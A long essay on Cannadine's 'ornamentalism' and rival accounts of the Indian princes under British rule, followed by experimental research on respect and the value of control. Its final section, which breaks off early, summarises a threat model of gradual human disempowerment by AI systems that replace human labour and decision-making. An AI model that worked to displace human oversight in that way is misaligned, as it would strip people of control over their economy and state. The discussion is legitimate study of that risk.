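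A ruler acquiesces in an arrangement when he goes along with it because the alternatives are worse, but he is satisfied only if he would keep it even when he could safely change it. Krishnaraja acquiesced without being satisfied, since he handed over his government without complaint in 1831 and asked for it back eight years later. There is plenty of evidence that the princes acquiesced in British supremacy, but very little that they would have chosen it freely. By the 1920s they were organising to have their rights defined.

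## How historians explain the system

The princes accepted British supremacy without having chosen it, yet both sides put enormous effort into gun salutes, sashes and bows. Some historians think the ceremonies expressed how the British saw society, and others think they were a cheap way to rule. More recent writers focus more on how the princes used the ceremonies. The disagreement over British motives bears on whether rank could make up for lost power, because a title is worth more when those who grant it regard its holder as a fellow aristocrat than when they are humouring him.

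### Rank before race

In *Ornamentalism* (2001), David Cannadine argues that the British saw their empire as a larger version of their own society. Most Britons, he thinks, pictured Britain as a hierarchy running from the monarch down to the labourer, and they looked for the same hierarchy abroad. In India they took the princes for aristocrats and the big landowners for squires. Cannadine uses "ornamentalism" to mean the titles, honours and ceremonies that made this hierarchy visible and united it under one Crown. The word plays on *Orientalism* (1978), in which the literary scholar Edward Said argued that Europeans had defined the East as their own inferior opposite.

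Cannadine opens with a London party in 1881, where the Prince of Wales insisted that King Kalakaua of Hawaii take precedence over the crown prince of Germany, the Prince's brother-in-law. When the German objected, the Prince answered, using a racial slur, that Kalakaua was either a king or an ordinary black man who had no business being there. Cannadine grants that the remark is offensively racist to modern ears, but the Prince had still put a Pacific islander ahead of the heir to the German empire. In Fiji, the governor's wife, Lady Gordon, admired the manners of the high-ranking Fijians, while her nurse looked down on them. Lady Gordon wrote that the Fijian ladies were her equals and the nurse was not, but that she did not like to tell the nurse so.

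Most of his Indian evidence concerns lists and buildings. British India had an official table of precedence with seventy-seven ranks, which showed whether the government astronomer at Madras outranked the head of the botanical gardens at Calcutta. In 1893 Sir Roper Lethbridge, a Devon country gentleman and former Conservative MP, published *The Golden Book of India*, a directory of princes and nobles dedicated to the Queen-Empress. It was a private version of the official register that London had refused to give Lytton in 1876.

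Cannadine also argues that officials had a practical need for local partners, because British taxpayers would not pay for a large imperial staff. At home the gentry had always run the counties cheaply, and in his account officials found it natural to look for the same sort of people in India.

In *Prejudice behind the pomp and baubles*, MacKenzie (2001) objects that Cannadine mostly quotes people near the top of society. Businessmen, teachers, missionaries and junior soldiers did most of the empire's work, and MacKenzie suspects that race shaped their world far more than honours did. White workers in South Africa sided with each other against black workers. MacKenzie also doubts that a Zulu king would have been given Kalakaua's place at the party.

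The point about sources matters less for the princes, because the people who dealt with them were senior. Even so, race could count for more than rank. Keen quotes a confidential note of 1905 by Sir David Barr, the Resident at Hyderabad. When Barr arrived, Hyderabad nobles often came to Residency dinners and dances at which English ladies were present. He stopped inviting Indians to dances and restricted official dinners to men. He still invited ladies when the Nizam dined, so the ruler's rank exempted him from a racial rule that applied to his nobles.

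Without denying British racism, Cannadine claims that the British tended to rank people by race when they thought of them collectively, and by social position when they thought of them as individuals. Barr's rule fits this quite well, but the distinction is a little too convenient, since almost any insult can count as collective. Some of the most contemptuous remarks were about particular men. In 1887 Lord Dufferin, then Viceroy, described Holkar to the minister in London as "a burly, ill-mannered, vulgar Mahratta". "Mahratta" is evidently part of the insult, although the rest could be plain snobbery, since a British peer might have written much the same about a rich brewer.

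Curzon, the Viceroy, complained in 1902 that in England any man with a turban, enough jewels and "a black skin" passed for a miniature Akbar. The complaint supports both Cannadine and his critics. It shows that English hostesses and town councils treated Indian rulers as royalty, as Cannadine would expect, but also that Curzon thought this absurd.

A favourable reviewer in The New York Review of Books accepts that racial feeling was pervasive, particularly around 1900, but agrees with Cannadine that historians have exaggerated its part in ordering the empire. The reviewer also rejects a *Guardian* writer's claim that the empire rested on the same racist principles as Nazi Germany, and points to the many British medical officers who died fighting plague in India. The Nazi comparison is easy to rebut, but a more moderate critic could say that the British had won India by force and that a book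 about ceremony gives readers little sense of this. Codell makes roughly this point about the durbars, writing that their splendour only thinly disguised the sword on which British rule relied.

### Was it only expediency?

In *A Bit of Bunting*, an *Atlantic* review named after Lytton's phrase, Schwarz (2001) accuses Cannadine of turning expediency into principle. Schwarz argues that nearly every empire has worked through local rulers where it could, because this is cheap and causes little trouble. In Uganda in the 1890s, twenty-five British officials claimed authority over three million people, which they could not have done without the local aristocracy's help. The British could see that these aristocrats were useful without admiring them.

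His best argument is about timing. If a love of hierarchy had shaped British policy, the Company should have been kindest to the princes in the 1820s and 1830s, when Britain was least democratic. Instead, its reformers were attacking landlords and training a Western-educated middle class to replace India's traditional leaders. Lord Dalhousie, Governor-General from 1848 to 1856, favoured "getting rid of those petty intervening principalities". The British began protecting the princes only after the revolt of 1857, while Parliament was giving more people the vote at home.

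Cannadine has a partial answer to the charge that he ignores the earlier period. He says that the British had always held two views of India, one hostile to its old order and one friendly to it, and that the friendly view prevailed after 1857. He thereby concedes that a military emergency, rather than a theory of society, decided which view won.

The letters of the men who designed the system mostly support Schwarz. Disraeli thought that "Orientals" attached enormous value to very slight distinctions. In November 1876 Lytton told the Queen that a war with Russia in Central Asia would force Britain to withdraw troops from the interior of India, which would be safe only if the princes were loyal. Salisbury hoped the assemblage would give "the coloured races" some feeling towards the Crown besides the memory of defeat.

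Schwarz also finds it astonishing that the book never mentions British worries about the economy. MacKenzie adds that the capitalists who made the empire profitable often had no place in its system of honours. The jute barons of Dundee and Calcutta were extremely rich but largely unhonoured, and Cecil Rhodes never received an honour. If honours followed power, these men should have had more of them. This suggests that the honours system poorly reflected how the empire worked, though it may still show how officials liked to picture it. In Berar, for example, the British eventually gave the Nizam almost all the royal language he wanted but kept the cotton districts.

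Expediency explains why the British courted the princes, but not why they used coats of arms to do it. No Indian ruler had asked for heraldry, and khilats (robes of honour) would have been more familiar. Lytton chose satin banners and trumpeters in medieval dress because he himself found them moving. Cannadine explains convincingly where such tastes came from, but is less convincing when he treats them as a reason for the policy. In a letter of 1876 Lytton called the princes "a great feudal aristocracy which we cannot get rid of", and he seems to have believed both that they were a great feudal aristocracy and that the British were stuck with them.

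Hansen (2002), in *Ornamentalism and Orientalism*, finds a contradiction in Cannadine's book. Cannadine says he does not know what an "imperial project" is and doubts that one ever existed, yet he describes the British trying to arrange all their subjects in a single hierarchy, which sounds much like such a project. Cannadine would do better to keep to his doubts, because a government with that project would hardly have turned down Lytton's proposal for an Indian peerage, the most obvious way to carry it out.

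British behaviour in 1947 is also awkward for his argument. Lord Mountbatten, the last Viceroy and a great-grandson of Queen Victoria, had as much reason as anyone to feel solidarity with fellow royals, but MacKenzie notes that he abandoned the princes "with alacrity". This infuriated Sir Conrad Corfield, the official in charge of relations with them, whose anger suggests that some officials had taken the promises seriously.

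### Keen's objection

Keen accepts that the British placed the princes high in their social hierarchy, but she criticises Cannadine for not emphasising how far that hierarchy was also meant to hold them down. In Indian political tradition, she writes, anyone strong enough to control men and resources could act like a king and expect to be treated as one. After 1858 a ruler's standing came instead from his loyalty to the British monarch. In 1872 the Viceroy, Lord Northbrook, met Holkar and ten other central Indian rulers and reported that he had taken care to say "allegiance to the British Crown", because he had heard that Holkar was inclined to behave as an equal.

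Near the end of his chapter on honours, Cannadine does observe that an honour raised its holder and also placed him formally below the monarch. He quotes an authority on India who thought that anyone who accepted the Crown's decorations owed it something in return. The disagreement is therefore partly about emphasis. Cannadine could add that all aristocracies work this way, since an English duke also knelt to his sovereign.

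But the comparison with a duke supports Keen's argument. The princes had a duke's robes, but unlike a duke they had no seat in the House of Lords, needed permission to visit Paris, and had an official living nearby to report on their households. They also governed countries, which no duke had done for centuries, so the British were treating them as a kind of aristocrat that no longer existed in Britain.

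Keen also disagrees more broadly with earlier historians such as Thomas Metcalf, who called the last decades of the nineteenth century a "golden age" for the princes because the British had stopped annexing states and started cultivating their rulers. She argues that British support for an adult ruler often meant little more than a political officer refereeing quarrels in his state, while ministers and bureaucrats took over the work of government. The two historians are judging different things, since the princes' thrones were more secure than before even though many princes had less part in governing.

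### Cohn and the meaning of the durbar

Keen and Cannadine both rely heavily on Bernard Cohn. His essay *Representing Authority in Victorian India* (2012, first published in 1983) begins with the British after the revolt, a small, foreign ruling group that had just demonstrated its military superiority over a quarter of a billion people. Cohn argues that over the next twenty years the British codified a theory of authority, which set out the proper order of the groups in Indian society and each group's relation to the rulers. By making their Queen the sovereign of India in 1858, they also turned themselves from outsiders into insiders.

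The ceremonies expressed this theory. Cohn's central claim is that the Mughal durbar joined a subordinate to his ruler and gave him a share of the ruler's authority, whereas the British durbar displayed his obedience. Changes in physical contact are good evidence for this claim. In 1828 Edward Raleigh, who toured Bengal with the Governor-General, Lord Amherst, described how an Indian ruler would be embraced on entering the durbar tent. The Governor-General might then take his visitor's arm while they inspected the presents. Keen, following the historian Elizabeth Collingham, takes these gestures as signs of respect and some equality. By the time of the Delhi assemblies, the British had dropped the embrace and expected homage.

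The early governors did not necessarily feel warmth towards the princes. Lord Auckland, who governed India from 1836 to 1842, detested embracing rajas, according to his sister, but he did it anyway. His successors fifty years later did not have to. Auckland's dislike does little to weaken Cohn's argument, which is about what the embrace meant to the people watching.

Cohn also argues that the British fixed India in a ranked order largely of their own making. The salute table strongly supports this, since the British drew it up themselves and then hardly changed it. Sundaram quotes Cohn's description of the Delhi durbar as colonialism's "hyperbolic historical fantasy". *Mimesis and Assemblage* (Svensson 2017), a Lund University working paper, similarly connects the three durbars, and a fourth "non-durbar" of 1936–38, with British efforts to base paramountcy on symbols and rituals that people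 already associated with rightful authority.

Cohn probably makes the Mughal court sound more like a partnership than it was. He also explains what the British meant by a ceremony better than he explains what the princes took it to mean. When Salar Jung changed "allegiance" to "alliance", he was rejecting the new meaning while still taking part in the ceremony. The British were also never the only source of rank, since the Rajputs went on ranking each other by descent regardless of the gun salutes the British gave them.

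Cannadine agrees with much of this. He writes that under British rule more Indians than ever before were drawn or forced into the ritual ranking of caste, so he too thinks the British helped to create the order they claimed to have found. He and Cohn differ mainly over where the British got their picture of India. Cannadine thinks it came from English society, while Cohn gives more weight to British theories about India's own past. Cohn also saw a conflict between these theories, because officials wanted both to preserve India as a feudal order and to modernise it in ways that would destroy that order. This fits the evidence better than the idea that the British had a single vision of India, since the same government forbade princes to print crowns on their writing paper and sent them tutors in political economy.

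If Cohn is right about what the ceremonies meant, they were badly suited to making up for lost power, since each one displayed the loss in public. A prince could then enjoy the honour only by ignoring part of its meaning or reinterpreting it.

### The hollow crown of Pudukkottai

Nicholas Dirks, who studied under Cohn, applied this kind of history to the small southern kingdom of Pudukkottai in *The Hollow Crown* (1987). He argues that its early rulers built their kingdom with gifts. A man who served the Raja in war received tax-free land, often with a title and emblems, and his position in his village and even within his caste depended on how close he was to the Raja. Land and honour were parts of the same gift, and both gave the Raja followers.

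Dirks was arguing partly against the French anthropologist Louis Dumont, who had held that in Hindu society the priest's purity ranked above the king's power. Dirks replied that in Pudukkottai the king had been at the centre of the social order, and that caste came to look like a purely religious system only after the British had stripped kingship of its political role.

The British gradually changed the Raja of Pudukkottai's relationship with his followers. After they ended local wars, he had no military use for his warriors. Then the land settlement of 1888 put his palace servants on wages. The Raja kept his throne, festivals and titles, but his gifts no longer tied anybody to him. Dirks argued that colonial rule had turned Pudukkottai into a "theatre state". He took the phrase from Clifford Geertz, who had used it for the old kingdoms of Bali, where he thought ceremony was the whole purpose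 of the state.

Dirks gives the most exact account of how a king can keep his ceremonies after they have lost their function, because he traces changes in landholding. Many writers have called the princes puppets, but Dirks could identify the transaction in which a servant stopped depending on his Raja.

The main objection is that royal ritual kept some force elsewhere. The Maharaja of Mysore had lost his government altogether, yet thousands of families still depended on his palace for work and food. Pamela Price, in *Kingship and Political Practice in Colonial India* (1996), studied two large landed estates in the Tamil country. Their holders were descended from rulers and had even less formal authority than the Raja of Pudukkottai, but she found that ideas about royal honour and generosity still shaped local politics. Pudukkottai may also be an extreme case, because it was small and, during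 the years of the land settlement, had a new young Raja and an exceptionally able minister whom the British trusted.

Cannadine denies that the princes wore "hollow crowns", arguing that the British still regarded them as India's natural leaders between the wars. But British regard doesn't show that a prince had power, since officials could think very highly of a raja who had no control over his own servants. Cannadine's evidence about money is stronger. By his figures, the Maharajas of Mysore had more than £2 million a year between the wars, and spent part of it on hospitals, schools and electricity as well as on a palace modelled on St Paul's Cathedral. Being able to fund such public works suggests that a ruler still had some power, even if his ministers signed the contracts.

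A crown could therefore be hollow in one state and still carry considerable authority in the next. A good way to tell the difference is to use Dirks's method and find out whether anyone still needed the ruler's gifts.

### Princes who used the system

Since the 1970s a number of historians have stopped treating the princes as merely decorative. Barbara Ramusack's first book, *The Princes of India in the Twilight of Empire* (1978), described their relations with the British as a system of patrons and clients. Clients are weaker than their patron, but they have something he wants, and they can demand more for it when he needs it badly. This accounts well for relations during the two world wars and for the concessions over Berar in the 1930s. On this view honours were one of several rewards the British gave the princes, and it makes little sense to ask whether they were enough without looking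 at the others.

Manu Pillai attacks the caricature of the idle maharaja in *False Allies* (2021), a book on the rulers whom the artist Ravi Varma painted. His first example is an 1887 portrait of Asvathi Tirunal, a sixteen-year-old prince of Travancore, on a tricycle, wearing English trousers, a dark coat and a pocket watch. Tricycles were fashionable, and Queen Victoria owned one. The prince later took a university degree, and in 1888 Travancore set up one of the first legislatures in India.

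A critic at Simla, the summer capital, hated the picture and thought the prince should have worn flowing white robes and a jewel or two. The same year, Dufferin hoped that the ruler of Cooch Behar, one of the princes coming to London for the jubilee, would "dress in native costume" and look like the British idea of a raja. Pillai concludes that the British wanted princes to be modern and exotic at once, and never quite equal. This is a difficulty for *Ornamentalism*, because if the British had been looking for people like themselves, a studious young man in a dark coat should have pleased them.

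Manu Bhagavan's *Sovereign Spheres* (2003) makes a related case about education in Baroda and Mysore. The British justified their rule by claiming to bring progress to India. A prince who founded colleges, or a university, as Mysore did in 1916, weakened that claim without openly opposing British rule. Codell looks for resistance in dress and pictures. She treats the Gaekwar's plain clothes in 1911 as a political act, and notes that some maharajas hired photographers to record celebrations in their own states, so the Viceroy did not control all the photographs of princely ceremony.

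Even bad government could be a way of evading British control. Keen cites Robin Jeffrey, a historian of the southern states, who thought that much princely "misrule" came from the impossible position the British had put the rulers in. A prince who could not control his official bureaucracy might govern instead through palace favourites, who did answer to him, and the Resident would then report that he was under their influence.

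Historians of this school can find resistance almost anywhere, which weakens their argument. Plain clothes, a tricycle, a university and a corrupt favourite cannot all count as opposition to the British unless there is evidence that the ruler meant them that way or suffered for them. Sayajirao's case is strong because he suffered for his independence. Asvathi Tirunal's is weaker because he wanted British approval and partly got it. Curzon, who disliked most princes, called him a man of culture.

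These historians have also tended to write about large, well-run states, which had admirable rulers and left good records. Pillai is aware of the criticism of the princes, and his epigraph is a taunt from 1967 in which Indira Gandhi, then prime minister, told people to ask the maharajas how many wells they had dug. Gandhi had a political reason to attack them, but it was a reasonable question for the subjects of several hundred obscure states to ask.

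### Sovereignty as a legal argument

Some of the newest work treats the princes' sovereignty as a contested legal question. Priyasha Saksena's *Sovereignty, International Law, and the Princely States of Colonial South Asia* (2023) follows disputes in which both sides used the language of international law. British officials argued that sovereignty could be divided and that the British held the larger part, while the states' own lawyers and ministers defended the states' jurisdiction. Neither side could make its definition of sovereignty final.

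On this view, the Nizams' use of their formal sovereignty over Berar was part of a wider pattern. Officials who fought over words such as "throne" or "allegiance" were making and blocking legal claims, though they may also have been vain or pedantic. A prince might then have wanted the marks of a sovereign because they were useful in an argument about a railway or a court, and not necessarily as consolation for lost power.

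The princes usually lost their legal disputes with the British, as they did before the Indian States Committee, but legal language let a ruler delay the British and sometimes embarrass them. Legal argument was also expensive, so historians can learn little from it about the rulers of the smallest states. In work published in 2024, Segura-Garcia goes beyond legal disputes to examine Sayajirao's contacts with Indian exiles overseas.

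### What the documents could decide

Throughout this work, historians disagree about whether the British believed in the hierarchy or only used it, and about whether the princes believed in it.

Most Viceroys probably both believed in the system and used it. Private letters can show how much a particular official did of each. The New York Review of Books points out that Curzon called the princes his colleagues in public but thought most of them useless. The same review quotes Lord Hamilton, who told Curzon privately in 1900 that the princes, and the Rajputs especially, were "such gentlemen" and very pleasant to deal with. Hamilton was presumably sincere, since his only audience was Curzon, who disagreed. He also thought many princes were childish, so his liking for them did not necessarily mean he wanted them to govern.

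Relying only on letters between senior officials may also mislead historians. Keen noticed that Viceroys and ministers in London made general remarks about the East much more freely than the political officers who worked in the states. Their correspondence therefore contains plenty of theory about race or feudalism, while the Residents' files are full of boundary disputes and unpaid bills. Keen used these files heavily and concluded that officials were muddling through. Cannadine spent more time on ceremonies, buildings and portraits, and found a world view in them. Each historian's conclusion partly reflects what the sources were made to convey.

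The best test of whether the British believed in princely rank would be decisions in which respecting it meant giving something up. Their refusal to create an Indian peerage and their decision to keep Berar are evidence against belief. Small inconveniences they accepted, such as Lytton's two days of return visits at Delhi, are evidence for it. Nobody seems to have found a case in which the British gave up a valuable province or an important power simply because a prince's rank entitled him to it.

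The evidence for the princes is much thinner. The papers that could settle the matter are those they did not expect the British to see, such as letters to other rulers, orders to ministers and palace accounts, often in Indian languages. These might show whether a ruler boasted to his family about two extra guns in his salute, or joked about them. It would be even more useful to know what he called the Viceroy when no British people were present.

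## Experiments on status and control

Psychologists and economists can run small experiments on respect and control, which historians cannot do with past rulers. They can give out awards at random and observe what people do next, or measure how much money people will give up to make a decision themselves. If respect can make up for a lack of control, people who get more respect should mind less about having no say, or accept less money for giving up their say. Most experimenters have studied either respect or control, so the evidence on whether one can replace the other is mostly indirect.

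### Respect among peers

Dozens of studies have found that people with more money and education are only slightly happier than others. In *The Local Ladder Effect* (2011), a working paper that appeared in *Psychological Science* the following year, Anderson, Kraus and colleagues suspected that people care more about the respect of those they meet every day. In each of four studies, they measured well-being by combining life satisfaction, good moods and the absence of bad ones.

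The first study covered 80 members of twelve American student groups, such as sororities. Each student's status score combined how much the other members respected them, how respected they felt, and how many leadership posts they had held. Students who scored one standard deviation higher in status were about a third of a standard deviation higher in well-being. Family income made almost no difference.

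Counting leadership posts doesn't separate respect from control, because the president of a sorority is respected but also runs it. The other studies have the same problem. *Respect Matters More Than Money for Happiness in Life*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release about the research, describes local standing as bringing respect, influence and a place in the group together.

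In the second study, the researchers tried to separate these benefits by asking 315 Americans online how much respect, power and acceptance they had in the three groups that mattered most to them. Respect predicted well-being with a coefficient of 0.30, after the researchers allowed for income, education, sex, ethnicity and how outgoing people were. The coefficient fell to 0.15 when they also allowed for how powerful people felt. It fell to 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero, when they allowed for feeling accepted instead.

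Anderson and colleagues conclude that respect makes people happier because it makes them feel both powerful and accepted. If so, someone who was respected but plainly had no power would miss part of the benefit but might still get the rest. The data cannot confirm this, because all the answers came from the same questionnaire and cheerful people may rate themselves higher on everything.

To test whether respect causes happiness, the researchers asked 228 people to imagine a ladder and compare themselves with somebody at the top or the bottom. On a ladder of respect, people who compared themselves with somebody at the bottom reported higher well-being than those who compared themselves with somebody at the top. On a ladder of wealth, education and jobs, the direction of the comparison made no difference. But the instructions for the respect ladder mentioned "influence" as well as respect and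 admiration, so even here the researchers did not vary respect alone. The effects also came from a brief thought exercise and may not last.

The fourth study followed 116 business students from a month before graduation until nine months after it. Their happiness generally rose if they felt more respected in their new jobs than they had among their classmates, and fell if they felt less respected. This is the most realistic of the four studies, but graduates who gained respect at work probably also gained authority, which could explain some of the change in their happiness.

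The studies are good evidence that everyday respect matters, probably more than income does. They are weaker evidence about formal honours, since a person can hold a grand title and still have colleagues who think little of him. None of the studies included anyone who gained respect while losing power.

### An award for new Wikipedia editors

Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested a formal honour. Volunteers write Wikipedia, and many newcomers soon give up. Every month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus listed new editors on the German-language site who had done acceptable work and randomly chose 150 of them for an award called the "Edelweiss with Star". Winners got a small picture on their discussion page and a place on a public list. They got no money, and because most used pseudonyms, the award could hardly help their careers.

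She compared 1,617 winners with 2,390 editors who had been eligible but had not won.

| Time after the award | Winners who were active | Other editors who were active |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| First quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

The difference in the fifth quarter could easily be chance, but an effect lasting a year is impressive for an award that was only a picture of a flower. Winners were also more willing to do dull work. In the first month, 19 per cent of them took part in the discussion pages where editors coordinate, compared with 13 per cent of the others. The later results are harder to interpret because some winners received higher awards in the first two quarters, and Gallus did not give those out at random. She thought that editors who had tried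 for a higher award and failed to get it might become discouraged.

Gallus could not tell exactly why the award worked. Some winners wrote that they were happy somebody had noticed their efforts, and one promised to live up to the honour. Only 94, about 6 per cent, displayed it on their personal page, although others may have been too modest to do so. Nobody told the winners that they had been chosen at random from a group of deserving newcomers, and the award might have meant less to them if they had known.

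She also warns against trusting a surprising result too quickly. She calculates that if such an effect had a 5 per cent chance of being real before the experiment, a statistically significant result would raise that to about 51 per cent. Further experiments that found the same effect would raise it much more.

The award kept some newcomers contributing, which is a kind of loyalty. But these newcomers had not lost any control, so the result is not evidence that honours make up for losing it. Also, Gallus measured whether they came back, and a volunteer can do that while thoroughly dissatisfied with how the site is run.

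### What a decision is worth

Economists have tried to measure how much people value control itself, which is difficult because control is usually useful. A person may choose her own investments because she expects to earn more, so her choice does not show that she values choosing for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz designed an experiment to separate these two motives, reported in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013), which *Econometrica* published in 2014.

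In one experiment, two people share a project, and one of them starts with the right to run it. Whoever runs it chooses between two versions, one better for each person, and decides how much effort to put in. Effort is a number from 0 to 100 that equals the percentage chance of success, and more effort costs more points. The person who starts with the right to run the project can hand it over, but she has to set a minimum for her partner's effort without seeing his choice. If his effort reaches her minimum, he runs the project. Otherwise she keeps it.

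Her minimum shows how good the deal must be before she will give up control. The table uses the payoffs from one version of the game.

| Her choice | Points if the project succeeds | Points if it fails | Chance of success | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep control, with effort of 60 | 184 | 64 | 60% | 136 |
| Hand over, with partner's effort of 40 | 190 | 100 | 40% | 136 |
| Hand over, with partner's effort of 60 | 190 | 100 | 60% | 154 |

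If she keeps control, she does best on average with an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points whether or not the project succeeds. If she hands control over, her partner pays for the effort and picks the version he prefers. When his effort is 40, she averages 136 points whether she keeps control or hands it over. Someone who cared only about average winnings would therefore set the minimum at 40.

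Suppose a participant sets it at 60 instead. She then refuses deals worth up to 153 points to keep one worth 136, and gives up control only at 154. She therefore values control at 18 points, or about 13 per cent of what she earns by keeping it.

This calculation leaves out that people may dislike risk or care what their partner earns. Keeping control is the riskier choice in the example, since she could end up with only 64 points. Bartling and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They showed each participant the gambles created by her own choices, without mentioning projects or partners, and asked for the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of each one. If she had found two gambles equally good when one came with control, but now asked for more money for the other, the difference was the value she placed on control itself.

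The 69 people in the first player's role, mostly students in Zurich, valued the gambles that came from handing over control 16.7 per cent more, on average, than those that came from keeping it. The gap in average winnings, the simpler measure used in the table, was 7.1 per cent. About 83 per cent of participants put a positive value on control, and 16 per cent apparently preferred not to have it. An earlier version of the experiment by Herz, with 36 people in this role, found a premium of 14.2 per cent.

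The researchers also tested whether people valued control only because they felt luckier when in charge. Participants could pay to roll the dice that settled the gambles, but 91 per cent would pay nothing. Dislike of losses did not explain the result either, since people who disliked losses more did not value control more.

When the researchers doubled the stakes, the value of control roughly doubled too, rising by 18.6 points, or a little over one Swiss franc. They infer that it could be substantial outside the laboratory. It might be, but such a small increase across only two levels of stakes is weak evidence of how people would treat their homes or careers.

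### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had each participant bet either on herself to answer a quiz question correctly or on a partner to answer a different one. A winning bet paid her $20. She had already estimated both chances. If she gave herself a 50 per cent chance and her partner 56 per cent, betting on herself would cost her an average of $1.20.

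Participants bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time, but would have done so only 56.4 per cent of the time if they had followed their own estimates. On average, they gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected winnings to rely on themselves.

People differed widely from the average in what they gave up for control. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) tested 108 people at the University of Delaware for their working paper, and 69 of them made choices that fitted a steady price for control. By one calculation, these 69 gave up $1.19 on average. A stricter calculation, which counted only people who had clearly chosen the worse bet, put the average at 62 cents. By the stricter method, 45 people paid nothing, 18 paid about $3 each to keep control, and six paid to avoid it.

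Participants almost always gave up control and bet on their partner when they thought the partner's chance of success was more than 20 percentage points better than their own. People may choose control more often when they are not shown what they give up for it. In the working paper, people who could see their own estimates bet on themselves 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with 64.9 per cent in a separate group that had made no estimates.

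People may also bet on themselves for reasons other than control. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* notes that they may enjoy making positive statements about themselves, or hope that others will treat them better for it. A student who bets on her own answer could be protecting her self-respect, in which case part of the "control premium" reflects the value she places on status.

### Power over others and freedom from them

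In the Zurich game, the person in charge decided her own earnings and her partner's. Bartling and colleagues could not tell whether she enjoyed being in charge or disliked being under someone else's control. The two motives call for different remedies, since leaving people alone is enough if they dislike taking orders, but not if they want subordinates to command.

Bartling and colleagues found that participants valued control more when their interests agreed with their partner's than when they conflicted. They also quote Adam Smith's lectures of the 1760s, in which he blamed the persistence of slavery on the "love of domination". Their results do not fit this explanation very well, because somebody who loved to dominate should have valued control more when interests conflicted.

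*To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) reports nine experimental and correlational studies from Europe, the United States and India. People wanted power more when they thought of it as autonomy, or freedom from other people's influence, but not when they thought of it as influence over others. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for more power, while gaining influence did not.

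People with influence do not always have autonomy. A manager with fifty staff, for example, may be unable to choose when to take a holiday. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) combined new data on 298 people with existing data on 498. People with little autonomy also tended to have little influence, but people with a lot of influence did not have more autonomy than others.

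Economists have reached a similar conclusion about domination but disagree about what people want instead. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) report experiments in France and Japan that compared power, independence from others, and self-reliance as motives. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, which supports the Zurich result, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis from Hamburg, links the value of control to a preference for self-determination and, when people stood to lose money, also to a wish that others would not interfere. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes work by Neri and Rommeswinkel, who found that people prefer others not to affect their earnings.

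The two views imply different reactions when an impersonal rule or a coin toss settles a matter. If people mainly dislike interference, they should be fairly content with this, but if they want to rely on themselves, they should like it no more than having a boss decide.

Even a little control over a result may matter a lot to people. *Don't patronize me!* also cites an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted much better than they did, unless they could slightly influence the predictions. They apparently did not need full control.

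### Whether respect can replace control

The best evidence of substitution concerns power and choice, which Ena Inesi and her colleagues treat as control over other people and control over one's own life. In their research, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, people who lacked power wanted more choice, and people with plenty of choice did not try as hard for power. Together with the findings of Lammers and colleagues, this suggests that someone who has lost authority over others might be reasonably content with control over his own affairs.

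There is no comparable evidence that respect reduces the desire for control. Anderson and colleagues' second study gives some reason to doubt that it does, because respect seemed to benefit people partly by making them feel powerful. Someone who knows he decides nothing would probably get little of that benefit. But respect might still partly compensate for lost power, because being accepted mattered at least as much in the study as feeling powerful, and a person can be accepted without being in charge.

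A direct test would need four groups: people with both respect and control, only respect, only control, and neither. If respect can substitute for control, it should benefit people without control the most, and people who have respect should pay less to regain control. None of the experiments above included all four groups or measured how much people would pay.

Even a well-designed test of this kind would probably be short. The Zurich sessions lasted two to three hours, and participants earned an average of 75 francs. A participant who handed over one decision had another to make in the next round, and the rest of her life stayed the same. She also set the terms on which she would give up a decision, which people who lose power against their will usually cannot do.

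Evidence covering longer periods is less tidy. Bartling and colleagues cite studies in which entrepreneurs and scientists accepted lower earnings for more independent work. These people gave up money for years, but they had chosen their careers and many could have gone back to an ordinary job. Bartling and colleagues also mention the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, whose merger collapsed in 1998 because their executives could not agree on who would decide what. The companies merged two years later, after one chief executive had retired. Although the stakes were enormous, observers called the dispute a "clash of egos", and it is impossible to say how much of it was about control and how much was about rank.

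A permanent loss of power might hurt less than the experiments imply, because people get used to many things. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people may adapt to a higher income but go on enjoying respect, though they did not test this. If so, respect could be a good long-term consolation. But a permanent loss might also hurt more, since people who never make decisions may get worse at making them and find it harder to take back control.

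The experiments on control were also designed to exclude its practical value and measure what value remains. In Zurich the researchers fixed the payoffs and made sure everyone got paid. Outside the laboratory, people need control to protect their income, their safety and whatever else they care about. Someone who has respect but no control depends on other people to keep respecting him, and can do little if they stop.

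## Ceremonial standing for people who have lost power to AI

The Indian princes lost power to other people, who then honoured them. Some researchers now worry that people in general could lose power to artificial intelligence (AI) while keeping its outward signs, such as elections and parliaments. Nobody can yet observe people in that position, so any comparison with the princes is an inference. But the princes' arrangement with Britain rested on several conditions, and one can ask which of them would hold for people who had lost power to AI.

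### Voting without deciding

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any machine seizing power. They give two reasons why these systems serve people as well as they do: people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to run. They think the second reason matters more. A state that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate and listen to them. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of national output in the United States has gone to pay for labour.

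If AI systems could do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, people would lose that leverage. A company that kept human managers in charge would lose business to one that did not, and governments would feel similar pressure from their rivals. People's deliberate influence would weaken too, since a strike achieves little when the employer does not need the strikers.

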